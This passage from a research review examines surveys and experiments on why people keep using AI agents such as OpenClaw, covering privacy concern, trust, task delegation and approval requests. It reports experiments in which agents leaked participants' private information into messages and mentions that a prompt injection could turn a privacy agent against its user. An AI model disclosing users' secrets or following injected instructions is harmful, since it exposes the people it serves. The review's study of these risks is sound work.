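| Relative advantage | 0.32 (liking) | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.23 |

The worries are about as strongly linked to users' feelings about an agent as the benefits are. But liking the agent has more than twice as strong a link to the intention to keep using it as distrust does.

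The effects of the worries are very small on the questionnaire's scale. If a user's privacy concern were one standard deviation higher, at 4.03 instead of 3.21, the model's predicted intention to keep using the agent would be 3.86 instead of 3.90. The prediction would be about 3.79 for a user who scored one standard deviation higher on all three worries, and about 4.17 for a user who scored that much higher on all three benefits.

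Among people who already use OpenClaw, those who plan to continue differ from the rest mainly in how useful and clever they find it, and much less in how little they worry. That is a reasonable reading of the table as a whole, but not of every pair of rows, since the intervals for personalisation and perceived risk, for instance, overlap in size. The figures are also less certain than the table suggests, because a recalculation from Du's published correlations puts the benefits even further ahead of the worries.

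Developers still need to take privacy seriously, and Du recommends stronger data protection, clearer explanations and more user control. A small effect on users' intention to continue doesn't show how much harm a leak would do. Users may also respond to worry in ways that Du's questions don't cover, such as keeping OpenClaw but refusing to connect it to their mailbox.

### Why one survey of users cannot show cause

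Du describes the links as influences, but the direction of each one comes from the theory. The data would look much the same if some of the influence ran the other way. For example, a student may play down her distrust of OpenClaw because she has already decided to keep using it.

Fit measures can't show which way causation runs in a simple chain of three attitudes, because the chain fits equally well in both directions. If privacy concern raises distrust with a coefficient of 0.5, and distrust changes intention with a coefficient of −0.4, then privacy concern and intention correlate at 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. If intention instead changed distrust, and distrust changed privacy concern, the same two coefficients would again give −0.2.

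A factor missing from Du's model, such as technical skill, may also affect several attitudes at once. A programmer who knows how to confine OpenClaw to a single folder may worry less and also get more out of it. Any effect of that skill could then show up in the model as an effect of the worries or the benefits.

The wording of the questionnaire probably also makes benefits look more important relative to worries. Agreeing with any of the 27 statements indicates more of the attitude it measures. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore score high on benefits, worries and intention alike. Their answers exaggerate the link between benefits and intention, and hide part of the link between worries and intention because that link is negative.

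Surveying only current users can also distort the links between attitudes, as well as the averages. People who worry a lot about privacy and see little use in OpenClaw probably never installed it or soon removed it. The very worried users who remain are mostly those who find it extremely useful and plan to keep it. Among current users, worry could therefore seem to have almost no bearing on the intention to keep using OpenClaw, even if it was the main reason others stayed away.

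Du acknowledges that the survey captures only one point in time and suggests following users for longer. That would at least show whether users' privacy concern rises before their intention to keep using the agent falls.

### Other models of agents

People who have not yet used an agent are a natural comparison. In July 2025, Hasselwander, Sunio and colleagues surveyed 407 such people in the Philippines for *Toward agentic AI*, all of whom had used generative AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers set quotas for age and gender to match the census. They described an assistant that would soon be available and would handle tasks across apps on the user's behalf, much like the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released shortly afterwards.

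The researchers measured willingness to accept the assistant and objection to using it as separate outcomes. The two were only moderately related (0.50 on a measure much like a correlation without a sign), so objection was not simply the opposite of willingness.

Perceived risk was more strongly linked to objection (path coefficient 0.38) than positive emotions about the assistant were (−0.25), whereas in Du's model liking outweighs distrust. The researchers didn't include a link from perceived risk to acceptance, so their model can't show how strong it would be. On the same correlation-like measure, however, perceived risk scored only 0.17 with acceptance, compared with 0.52 with objection.

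This helps explain Du's results. Du asked only about the intention to continue, which resembles acceptance, and found that it was only weakly related to the worries. If Du had also asked OpenClaw users about their objections, those might have been much more strongly related to the worries. Hasselwander and colleagues' respondents averaged about 3.55 out of 5 on perceived risk and nearly 4 on acceptance, so many of them must have been both willing and worried. Their risk scale is also broader than Du's, since it includes unease about sharing personal information, which Du counts as privacy concern, and doubts about reliability, which Du counts as distrust.

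Hasselwander and colleagues also looked for necessary conditions, those without which an outcome doesn't occur. They found that perceived risk was necessary for strong objection, meaning that nobody objected strongly without seeing at least some risk. Enjoyment, novelty, expected performance and expected ease of use were necessary for acceptance, but the thresholds were low. To reach 60% of the acceptance scale, respondents needed only about 22% of the scale for enjoyment and 10% for ease of use. Someone can easily meet these conditions and still not want the assistant, and the model as a whole explains only about a fifth of the differences in acceptance.

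Some researchers have studied continued use through app reviews instead of questionnaires. *Agentic AI as a service innovation* (2026) is based on 52,370 Google and Apple app store reviews of Manus, an agent that carries out complex tasks by itself. The researchers used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together, and matched these themes to attitudes. In their model, satisfaction is associated with the agent's autonomy, initiative and pursuit of goals, while trust depends mainly on how well the agent adapts, collaborates and persists. Both satisfaction and trust predict the intention to keep using the agent, and satisfaction is the stronger predictor.

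That agrees with Du's finding that liking matters more than distrust, and it comes from a different agent and a different kind of data. But the model covers six qualities of the agent and none of users' worries, so it can't show how much privacy concern or opacity would have added. The researchers also didn't ask reviewers whether they would keep using the agent. They inferred it from the reviews, and someone who deletes an app over a privacy worry may not leave a review.

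Two further models deal with how trust in agents forms. Dwivedi, Al-Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Experience To Trust*, also studied Manus and concluded that both what people think of it and how they feel about it shape their trust. *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?* surveyed 632 people in China and found that careful weighing of information and quick judgements based on simple cues both lead to use through trust. Du recommends that future models add trust.

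### Models of chatbots and of AI in general

Some surveys that seem to contradict Du are not about agents. *Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* (*Future Internet*, 2025) reports a survey of 365 adults in the European Union who had used AI-supported online services in the past year, such as a university website or the chatbot of a bank or helpdesk. These assistants mostly answer questions and give advice.

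Perceived transparency had the strongest direct link to the intention to use such assistants (0.39), followed by trust (0.26), visible safety limits (0.13) and usefulness (0.09). Perceived risk had a coefficient of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. This order is almost the reverse of Du's, where relative advantage, a form of usefulness, comes first and opacity last.

The models differ in a way that explains part of this. Transparency has its own direct link to intention in the *Future Internet* model, as well as one through trust. The two routes, together with a very small one through irritation at being steered, add up to its total effect:

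0.386 + 0.071 + 0.016 = 0.473.

Most of the effect is direct. Du's model has no direct link from opacity to intention, so the study could not have found one. But the simple correlation between opacity and intention in Du's data is only −0.22, so the model's structure is not the whole explanation.

The wording of the statements probably matters more. In the *Future Internet* survey, people rated whether "The assistant's explanations were clear and detailed" and whether they could verify its sources. Anyone who got a good answer from a chatbot is likely to agree with these statements, because the explanation is a large part of what a chatbot user wants. Du's respondents rated whether OpenClaw's decision-making was unclear to them. They may have agreed that it was and still been pleased that OpenClaw had sorted their files.

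The result for perceived risk comes from helpdesk chatbots, which can give wrong information but usually can't send an email in the user's name or delete an inbox. It therefore gives little reason to think that risk is unimportant for agents. *Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* concludes that risk affects intention indirectly, by lowering trust, but its estimate of this indirect effect is −0.014 with a standard error of 0.018, so the effect could easily be zero.

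In a survey in China, people who perceived more risk from AI tended to be slightly more accepting of it. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on 10,294 valid responses from face-to-face interviews across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. Its main analysis uses the 6,617 people who did not answer "do not know" to key questions. Respondents rated how acceptable they found eleven uses of AI, including household robots, medical robots and self-driving vehicles, and how far they agreed with statements about AI's benefits and risks.

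Perceived benefits had a much stronger link to acceptance, with a coefficient of 0.30, than perceived risks, with a coefficient of 0.06. The coefficient for perceived risks was also positive for the products most people had heard of, but it was not statistically significant for the least known products.

The researchers explain this with "vigilant trust", the idea that people can be open to AI and stay alert to its dangers. Their data fit this in one respect, since people with a generally trusting stance toward automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks. Knowledge is another possible explanation, because people who scored higher on AI literacy also saw more of both. The researchers controlled for literacy, but they measured it with only four questions and so are unlikely to have removed its influence entirely. The risk questions covered job losses and bias as well as privacy,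 and someone who fears that AI will take other people's jobs has no obvious reason to refuse a household robot. The survey asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether an agent's users become keener on it as they see more risk in it.

The strongest effect of privacy concern appears in a survey that asked whether people would disclose personal information to a chatbot, rather than whether they would keep using it. In *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, Niu, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,034 people in China who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao. They recruited participants through Credamo, as Du did, over two days in January 2025.

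Privacy concern had a coefficient of −0.54 on the intention to hand over personal data, about ten times the size of its indirect effect on continued use in Du's model. The main reason is probably that concern about personal data bears directly on whether people hand it over, but is only one of many things they consider when deciding whether to keep using a program. Privacy concern also varied more in this sample, with a standard deviation of 1.24 compared with 0.82 in Du's, on the same five-point scale.

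Niu and colleagues found that people who saw the chatbot as more autonomous were less concerned about privacy (−0.32) and trusted it more (0.22). They were also more willing to disclose information, by three routes:

- directly, 0.16
- through lower privacy concern, (−0.322) × (−0.541) ≈ 0.17
- through higher trust, 0.215 × 0.095 ≈ 0.02

The total effect of autonomy is about 0.35, and privacy concern mediates nearly half of it. "Autonomy" here means the belief that the system works independently and makes decisions effectively, so agreeing partly means rating the chatbot as good at its job. The chatbot also only writes text, however independently it works. The result is therefore not good evidence that people relax when an agent acts without asking them.

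Still, the large effect on disclosure matters for agents, because an agent can do little without access to the user's data. A worried OpenClaw user may well intend to keep using it, as most of Du's respondents did, but give it a separate email account with nothing private in it. Du's three questions about intention would not distinguish this user from one who lets OpenClaw read everything.

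## Which tasks people would hand over

Asking people about individual tasks gives a more detailed picture of what they would let an agent do. Wheeler and colleagues did this between April and July 2026 with their 289 US adults, whom they recruited partly through their own contacts and partly through Prolific.

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each of the 289 respondents rated one randomly selected task from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Respondents first read that an AI agent interprets inputs, makes decisions and takes actions by itself to achieve the user's goals. They then said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (the entire amount).

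### Why the same people rated every area

When each person rates both tasks, their general liking for AI affects both scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. Suppose Ben, who likes AI, would rate his willingness to hand over travel at 4 and budgeting at 3, while Carla, who dislikes it, would give them 2 and 1. If each rates both tasks, travel averages 3 and budgeting 2. If Ben rated only budgeting and Carla only travel, budgeting would lead by 3 to 2, even though both would rather hand over travel.

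The design supports comparisons between areas but not between individual tasks. Within each area, different people rated different tasks, and each task received fewer than 60 ratings on average, so the researchers did not test for differences between tasks. Everyone also rated the areas in the same order, with household tasks first and personal finance last, so tiredness may have affected some areas more than others.

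### Travel at the top, mental health at the bottom

| Area of life | Desired automation (0–4) | Privacy concern (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | between 2.46 and 3.09 |
| Communication | 2.37 | between 2.46 and 3.09 |
| Learning | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Household | 2.09 | between 2.46 and 3.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 3.32 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | 3.09 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 3.16 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 2.46 |
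| Mental health | 1.51 | 3.32 |

The average over all ratings is 2.06, close to "a moderate amount". The published distribution of answers gives a standard deviation of about 1.3, so each area's mean has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 points. The gap of 0.89 between travel and mental health is far too large to be due to chance. The five areas between 1.93 and 2.09 are too close to rank.

In some areas, people disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none". Support for complete automation was highest in communication, at 25.3%, and support for no automation was highest in mental health, at 31.8%.

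Privacy concerns don't explain this order well. Respondents were equally concerned about privacy in finance and mental health, but wanted over half a point more automation for finance. They were much less concerned about privacy in creative work, yet wanted slightly less automation for it than for finance.

Trust follows desired automation more closely. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents trusted an AI agent at 3.02 on average, a human worker at 3.41 and a team of a human and an AI at 3.43. Trust in the agent was lowest for mental health (2.49) and highest for learning (3.33) and travel (3.32). Although trust was nearly the same for learning and travel, respondents wanted a little less automation for learning. Someone may trust an AI to make flashcards and still want to do the studying herself. Trust also varied by task in Pochampally and colleagues' study, in which students used OpenClaw.

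Wanting to hand over a task also differs from wanting to pay for it. The median respondent would pay $5 once for an automated travel task and $15 for a workplace one. (Medians are safer here than means, because one answer was $200,000.)

Opinions about paid work also vary by task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

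### Many of the tasks are advice

Only about seven of the 45 descriptions clearly require an agent to change something or deal with someone else on the user's behalf: adjusting home systems, filling out job applications, booking travel, chasing lost baggage, scheduling appointments, contacting customer service and managing subscriptions. A chatbot could do much of the rest. The travel area, for instance, also includes making a packing list, comparing commuting routes and finding a restaurant, so its score of 2.40 isn't evidence that people want an agent to book their flights.

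The tasks were also hypothetical, and the main question asked respondents to imagine an AI that could do the whole task. The descriptions didn't say which files or accounts the agent would open. Someone who hands over "managing cancellations" in a questionnaire might hesitate when an agent asks for her bank password.

The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI. 54% used language models at least daily, whereas 27% of US adults in the Rutgers survey used AI every day. They therefore probably wanted more automation overall than the public would. The differences between areas may be more representative of the public, but the survey can't confirm that.

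### Letting the agent act while keeping approval

Respondents who wanted any automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight categories, which could overlap. Respondents asked for help such as suggestions or explanations in 66.2% of answers, and asked the AI to do the task or take an action itself in 48.0%. Both requests appeared in 25.6% of answers.

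One respondent wanted an AI to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which the agent carries out much of the task but leaves important decisions to the person.

However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included review, approval or a final choice by the user. This figure probably understates how many people want such control, because people weren't asked about it. Someone who asked for a cheap flight may have assumed she would choose the flight herself. When Accenture asked about approval directly, far more people supported an agent that waits for approval before paying than one that pays without it.

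The help people wanted differed by task. In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, they asked the AI to do the task itself, while in 91.9% of answers about emotional distress, they asked for support. Some people were content to check the AI's work afterwards. One wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then prove it had done so.

### What goes with wanting more automation

The researchers used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression, to find out which answers go together with wanting more automation. Like Du's path coefficients, each coefficient describes one link with the other factors held constant, but these are in points on the answer scales. The other factors include the area, the task and the respondent's age, income, education and general attitude to AI. The method allows for the similarity between one person's nine ratings, since treating them as ratings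 from nine people would make the results look more certain than they are. The main model uses the 2,366 ratings, from 263 people, that had no missing data.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to complete the task | 0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a human-AI team | 0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for the task before | 0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
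| Expected savings | 0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Fear that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Privacy concern | 0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

Someone who trusts the agent completely (5) would want about 1.9 points more automation than someone who doesn't trust it at all (1), if their other answers were the same. The figure for earlier use can't be multiplied this way, because people either had used AI for the task or had not.

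Even at the most negative value in the interval for privacy concern, people who are "not at all" and "extremely" concerned would differ by only about 0.14 points (4 × 0.036). Privacy concern also had no significant link with automation answers in a second model, which treated the five answers as ordered categories rather than equally spaced numbers.

Wanting to collaborate with the AI was not significantly linked to how much automation people wanted either (0.012). This fits the written answers, in which people often wanted the AI to do a lot and still wanted to be involved.

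The coefficients combine comparisons between different people with comparisons between the same person's tasks. The 0.473 coefficient may therefore partly reflect that people who trust AI more overall also delegate more overall. It doesn't measure how much more of a particular task someone would hand over if they came to trust the agent with it.

### Whether the privacy results conflict

Du found that people with more privacy concern were more distrustful, and that more distrustful people had less intention to keep using OpenClaw. In the delegation survey, privacy concern seems to make no difference to delegation. Both results can be true if privacy concern affects delegation by lowering trust, because the delegation survey's regression holds trust constant.

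Imagine that each extra point of privacy concern lowers trust by 0.3 points. (The 0.3 is invented, because Wheeler and colleagues don't report this link.) If the coefficients in the table are causal effects, the total effect of one extra point of concern on desired automation is

(−0.3 × 0.473) + 0.003 ≈ −0.14.

A person who is extremely concerned would then want over half a point less automation than someone who isn't concerned at all. The regression coefficient would still be 0.003, because it leaves out any effect that concern has through trust.

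*Regression and Causality* (2020) advises leaving mediators out of a regression meant to estimate a total effect. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, use drinking, smoking and death as an example. If drinking leads some people to smoke, a model that holds smoking constant leaves out the harm drinking does through smoking. They warn against reading the coefficients in one table as comparable effects. The coefficients of 0.473 for trust and 0.003 for privacy concern therefore can't show that trust matters over a hundred times as much.

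Du's own data give almost the same result if one analyses them in a similar way. Privacy concern correlates at −0.26 with intention and at 0.55 with distrust, and distrust correlates at −0.44 with intention. With distrust held constant, the standardised coefficient of privacy concern on intention is

(−0.26 − 0.55 × (−0.44)) ÷ (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03.

A link that is clear in the simple correlation nearly disappears, even within one sample that answered one questionnaire, so the results don't require us to suppose that Du's respondents cared about privacy and the others didn't.

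### Rival explanations and what they predict

The results are compatible, but this doesn't prove that privacy concern works through trust. Several explanations would produce a coefficient near zero in the delegation survey, but they would lead to different results in other tests.

| Explanation | Link between privacy concern and delegation, trust held constant | The same link without trust in the model | If the agent gets less access to private data |
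|---|---|---|---|
| Concern lowers trust, which lowers delegation | About zero | Negative | Trust and delegation rise |
| Concern also lowers delegation directly | Negative | Negative | Delegation rises by more than the change in trust explains |
| Privacy matters little | About zero | About zero | Concern falls, delegation stays the same |
| General unease about AI causes both concern and distrust | About zero | Negative | Trust and delegation hardly change |

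Du's correlation of −0.26 and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues both suggest that privacy matters more than the coefficient of 0.003 implies. In the experiment, participants were less concerned, trusted the agent more and were more willing to use it when it had no access to the information they wanted to keep private. General unease about AI can't easily explain that result, because the researchers assigned people to the different agents at random.

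Other researchers do expect a direct link. *When Trust and Privacy Pull in Opposite Directions*, a 2026 study of shopping with conversational AI, treats privacy concern as separate from trust, because a shopper can find an assistant reliable and still dislike what it does with her data.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 375 college students in China about AI services for mental health, such as chatbots that offer emotional support, in *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students’ Intention to Use*. Privacy concern was linked to a weaker intention to use the services, both directly and through lower trust. It was associated with lower trust (−0.209), and trust with a stronger intention to use the services (0.601). The direct effect was −0.086, and the indirect effects were −0.126 through trust alone and −0.016 through trust and then usefulness. The paths through trust therefore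 account for about 62% of the total effect of −0.228.

Privacy may matter more directly in that setting because using the service means revealing private distress, whereas a packing list reveals very little. The delegation survey could have missed this difference because its regression gives one average coefficient for all nine areas and doesn't test whether the link with privacy concern is stronger in some of them.

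Holding trust constant can also hide a direct effect, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains for mediators in general. For example, a man who worries a lot about privacy but still trusts an agent with his budget probably has some special reason, such as a friend who has used the agent for a year without trouble. The same reason may make him more eager to hand the task over, which would cancel out any direct effect of his worry. A coefficient of 0.003 is therefore weak evidence that there is no direct effect.

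The trust question may also have been too similar to the question about automation. Asking how much people trust an agent "to complete this task for you" comes close to asking whether they would let it do the task. In *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, a survey in which 1,100 people rated uses of AI in health care, trust and intention to use correlated at 0.81. If trust partly restates willingness, controlling for it removes the measured effect of most reasons for refusing, including privacy. Fear of losing fulfilment, the only worry that remained significant in the regression, would be less affected because people can trust an agent completely and still want to cook their own dinner.

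The 45 descriptions also named no company or data policy, so worried respondents couldn't tell whether their worry was justified or should affect their decision. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) concludes that the gap between privacy concern and protective behaviour depends more on whether users know a platform's policy on training AI with their data than on indifference.

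Among people willing to pay something for a one-time service, those whose privacy concern was one point higher would pay about 8% more, with other factors held constant. They may have been more concerned partly because they had more valuable tasks in mind, or they may have hoped that a paid service would protect their data better.

Wheeler and colleagues have data that could narrow down these explanations. Rerunning the regression without trust and desired AI leadership would show whether controlling for them had masked a negative link between privacy concern and delegation. The researchers also asked people who wanted little or no automation why, and the options included concern about the use of personal data and discomfort with sharing it, but they don't report how many people chose either one.

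## How data access and requests for approval change privacy concern and trust

The delegation survey didn't tell respondents what an agent would read or whether it would ask before acting. Zhang and colleagues controlled both in their group-chat experiment with 450 people in the US, so they could measure how each changes privacy concern and trust.

### How the experiment worked

Before the chat, participants answered questions about their own lives. Some listed their recent and planned work for a weekly meeting with colleagues. Others named a destination and a budget for a family trip they would discuss. Everyone also named three real things they would not want the others in the chat to know, such as a therapist appointment or credit card debt. The researchers turned the answers into calendar entries and notes for the agent.

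The agent then wrote five messages in the participant's name to two simulated people, Mary and Sam. The researchers scripted most of what Mary and Sam wrote, and some of their questions could prompt the agent to reveal private information. For example, if Sam asked whether the participant could make a workshop tomorrow, an agent that had read the calendar might reply that the participant was seeing a therapist.

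About 50 people used each of the nine versions of the agent, which combined three levels of data access with three levels of autonomy. The agent could read everything the participant had entered, everything except the three private items, or nothing. It either waited for approval of every message, asked for approval only when a second AI model detected sensitive content, or sent every message itself while the participant watched. Participants who had to approve a message could edit it first.

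### Why random assignment matters

The researchers randomly assigned people to the nine versions of the agent, so every group had similar proportions of skilled and anxious people, apart from chance differences. Traits such as technical skill, which may have distorted the links in Du's survey, therefore matter much less here. The agent's access was also fixed before anyone rated their concern, so the ratings can't have influenced it. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the version of the agent is the likely cause.

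A questionnaire about people's own agents could even give the opposite result, with full access linked to low concern, because people who let an agent read everything were probably less worried to begin with.

The researchers replaced 14 participants after the chat because the detector had not worked as intended for them. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. But 14 is a small number, and the main results held when they excluded everyone affected by a detector error, which left 390 participants.

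### Less access and fewer requests for approval

Among participants who approved every message, those whose agent had no access to their information were 2.07 points less concerned about privacy than those whose agent had full access (95% interval 1.38 to 2.76). They also trusted their agent 0.97 points more (0.53 to 1.41). Both scales run from 1 to 7.

Withholding only the three private items raised trust almost as much, by 0.88 points, and lowered concern by 1.39. It also raised willingness to use the agent by 1.10 points, compared with 0.97 for giving it no access. People could apparently accept an agent that read their calendar as long as it couldn't read the entries they wanted to hide.

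When the agent had full access, participants whose agent asked only about sensitive messages were 0.79 points less concerned about privacy than those who approved every message, and trusted the agent 0.49 points more. Full autonomy made no significant difference. Its estimated effect on concern was −0.23, with an interval from about −0.92 to 0.46, so it could still moderately raise or lower concern.

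These effects of autonomy apply only when the agent has full access. Adding up the published coefficients gives the average privacy concern for all nine versions, relative to an agent with full access that needs approval for every message:

| What the agent can read | User approves every message | Agent asks about sensitive messages | Agent sends everything itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
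| Everything except the private items | −1.39 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| Nothing | −2.07 | −1.04 | −1.44 |

The bottom row complicates the result. When the agent could read nothing, people whose agent asked for approval only for sensitive messages were about 1.03 points more concerned than people who approved everything. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 0.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

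A likely reason is that this agent had nothing private to ask about. The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, none in this group. Participants had learned that the agent would check with them about sensitive content, and then watched it send every message without asking.

Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that selective requests for approval weaken the effect of data access on privacy concern. Removing access lowered concern by only 0.24 points when the agent made selective requests, compared with 2.07 when people approved everything. But the effect shrinks partly because, when the agent had no access, concern was higher with selective requests than when people approved everything. The experiment therefore supports selective requests for agents that can reach private data, but not as a general way to reassure people.

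### The part played by perceived control

The researchers' explanation is that selective requests make people feel more in control of their information. With full access, perceived control was 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale when the agent asked selectively than when people approved everything. Each extra point of perceived control went with 0.48 points less privacy concern and 0.42 points more trust. The part of the effect on concern that runs through perceived control, a case of mediation, is therefore

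0.48 × (−0.48) ≈ −0.23.

The corresponding figure for trust is 0.20. For concern, the effect through perceived control is less than a third of the 0.79-point difference in the main analysis. The researchers conclude that selective requests work only through perceived control, because the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. But the direct effect was estimated at −0.65, with an interval from −1.32 to 0.02, so it could well be larger than the effect through control.

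Random assignment also supports only the first link, from the agent's behaviour to perceived control. The experiment did not randomly assign how much control participants felt, and participants rated control and concern in the same questionnaire. Someone upset by a leak might report little control and a lot of concern, even if neither caused the other.

Approving every message didn't give people the strongest sense of control. The researchers suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, but the study didn't measure fatigue, and five approvals in a short chat are unlikely to tire anyone. Another possible explanation is that sensitive messages stand out more when the agent stops only for those, although people who approved everything saw the same warnings.

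People felt most in control when they approved everything and the agent had no private items to reveal. In the two groups with these conditions, 86% felt in control, compared with a low of 42% among people who watched an agent with full access send everything itself. Seeing a secret in a draft may reduce people's sense of control even if they can delete it.

### How many people noticed the leaks

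When the agent had full access, its messages contained at least one private item for every participant. After the chat, the share of participants who thought the messages had contained sensitive information was 68% with selective requests, 62% when people approved everything and 58% with full autonomy. Overall, 37% overlooked information they had listed as private shortly before.

Zhang and colleagues take the 68% as evidence that selective requests help people spot leaks. But each group had 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is three people. The margin of error for the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better.

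Selective approval requests did not lead more people to delete private information, although slightly more people noticed it. With selective requests, 34 people noticed sensitive information and 28 of them (56% of the group) deleted at least one private item. Among those who approved everything, 31 noticed and 30 (60% of the group) deleted something.

The selective group's agent was designed to ask about sensitive content, but the detector also missed 24 messages that leaked participants' secrets. The agent sent those messages without asking, affecting 21 of the 50 participants. Feeling in control is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent protects someone's data.

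Better detectors would reduce this problem, but some would interrupt people more. The detector in the experiment used GPT-4o and caught 84% of the leaking messages. When the researchers tested newer models on the same messages, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 95% with 27 false alarms, and GPT-5.5 caught 98% with 106.

An earlier experiment suggests that people miss leaks even when they can compare an agent's message with their own. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 US adults to write a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work. They then saw an agent's version, which in this example revealed confidential information about their employer. Participants chose between the two messages before seeing any mention of privacy in the survey.

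Almost half (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% when counting only those who preferred the agent's version, and to 55.0% when also counting those who liked both. Many participants explained their choice by the tone or wording. The researchers deliberately picked six cases in which the agent leaked, so these figures don't show how often agents leak.

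### How far the chat experiment applies to real agents

In the group chat, the agent with full access always leaked private information. The 2.07-point difference therefore combines the effect of letting an agent read private information with the effect of seeing it reveal some. An agent with the same access that leaked nothing might have caused much less concern.

Participants also lost little by withholding data. Of those whose agent could read nothing, 86% found it useful, compared with 81% of those whose agent had full access. The task largely removed the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, because vague answers are often good enough in a group chat. On a real computer, someone who cuts off an agent's access may lose most of the benefit. For example, an agent can't use a student's meeting notes in an email to her professor unless it can open them.

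The researchers built the chat, which lasted only minutes, and Mary and Sam were fictional, so a leak had no real consequences. The experiment can't show whether concern fades after weeks of trouble-free use or how a real embarrassment would change it. The results are better evidence that access and selective requests matter than of how much they would change people's ratings of a real product.

### What users know about an agent's data collection

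Participants in the chat experiment learned beforehand what their agent could read, but users of real agents often get no such explanation. Jin and colleagues point out that even people who run OpenClaw at home may not easily see what it read to summarise a few messages, or what it saved for later.

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China about agents that operate a screen. Such agents take screenshots or read the code behind a web page, so they may collect information unrelated to the task. Many participants had no clear idea what the agents collected or passed on. Some suspected, without evidence, that companies used their data to train AI models or stored it on company servers. One said of the privacy documentation, "I'm never going to read it."

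Screenshots worried participants most, because a single image can show names, accounts and other details, and a company might reuse it for another purpose. The researchers describe some fears as mistaken, including the belief that an agent could collect company files from a laptop. Whether that belief is mistaken depends on the product and its settings, since an agent with access to the laptop's files could collect them.

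All 15 participants had used such agents or were familiar with them, 14 were men, and 11 had a master's degree or a PhD. The general public probably knows less about what agents collect and may have different worries.

Technical experience does not remove the uncertainty. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood the agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs. They were less clear about how the agents made decisions and used data behind the scenes.

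Pointing out private information to users can frustrate them if they can't control access to it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also had 14 people try three versions of a web agent. The first highlighted private information on the page and let users allow or deny access to it, the second only highlighted it, and the third did neither. People were more frustrated with the second version than with the first. One participant said of the second, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all."

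Trust differed significantly among the three versions, and 13 of the 14 participants preferred the one that offered a choice. Perceived control and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly. A test with so few people could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't contradict the larger chat experiment.

### Worry alongside too much trust

People can know little about an agent's data practices and still trust it with a lot. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) first interviewed 12 people in the US about managing their privacy across apps. One had been hesitant about ChatGPT but had since shared so much with it that the hesitation was gone.

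The researchers used the interviews, which did not ask about agents, to design nine imaginary agents that would manage people's privacy. They then showed these agents to 116 other people as short picture stories. The three most popular agents dealt with information that people had already shared. One found public accounts that could identify the user, one adjusted old posts as the user's preferences changed, and one regularly deleted the user's history. The last two would work without supervision.

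Some respondents expected privacy agents to be more accurate than they were, and one thought an agent would "minimize human errors". Others worried that a hacker would find all their data in one place, or that an agent with control of their social media posts would have too much power. Xu and Li consider some of the trust excessive, because AI models still struggle to judge what is appropriate to share with whom. A privacy agent also needs broad access to people's accounts, so a prompt injection could make it act against the user.

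The picture stories may have encouraged this optimism, since each ended with the problem solved. The researchers told respondents they were free to criticise the ideas, but none of the stories showed an agent making a mistake, such as deleting the wrong photo.

### Which data people would let an assistant share

Broad questions about privacy concern don't show which data people would let an agent use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 US adults to imagine that they were training a personal assistant. They answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. For each item, they could agree or refuse, either just this time or always.

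People's willingness to share data depended heavily on the purpose. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of the items in entertainment, but for only 22.2% in finance. Their answers also varied by data source within travel, where they chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for the calendar and 17.8% for cloud storage, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

The type of data mattered too. Participants withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it, and a child's name in 65%. They were much less careful with details that seemed harmless, sharing the name of their online workspace in 89% of cases where the task didn't need it.

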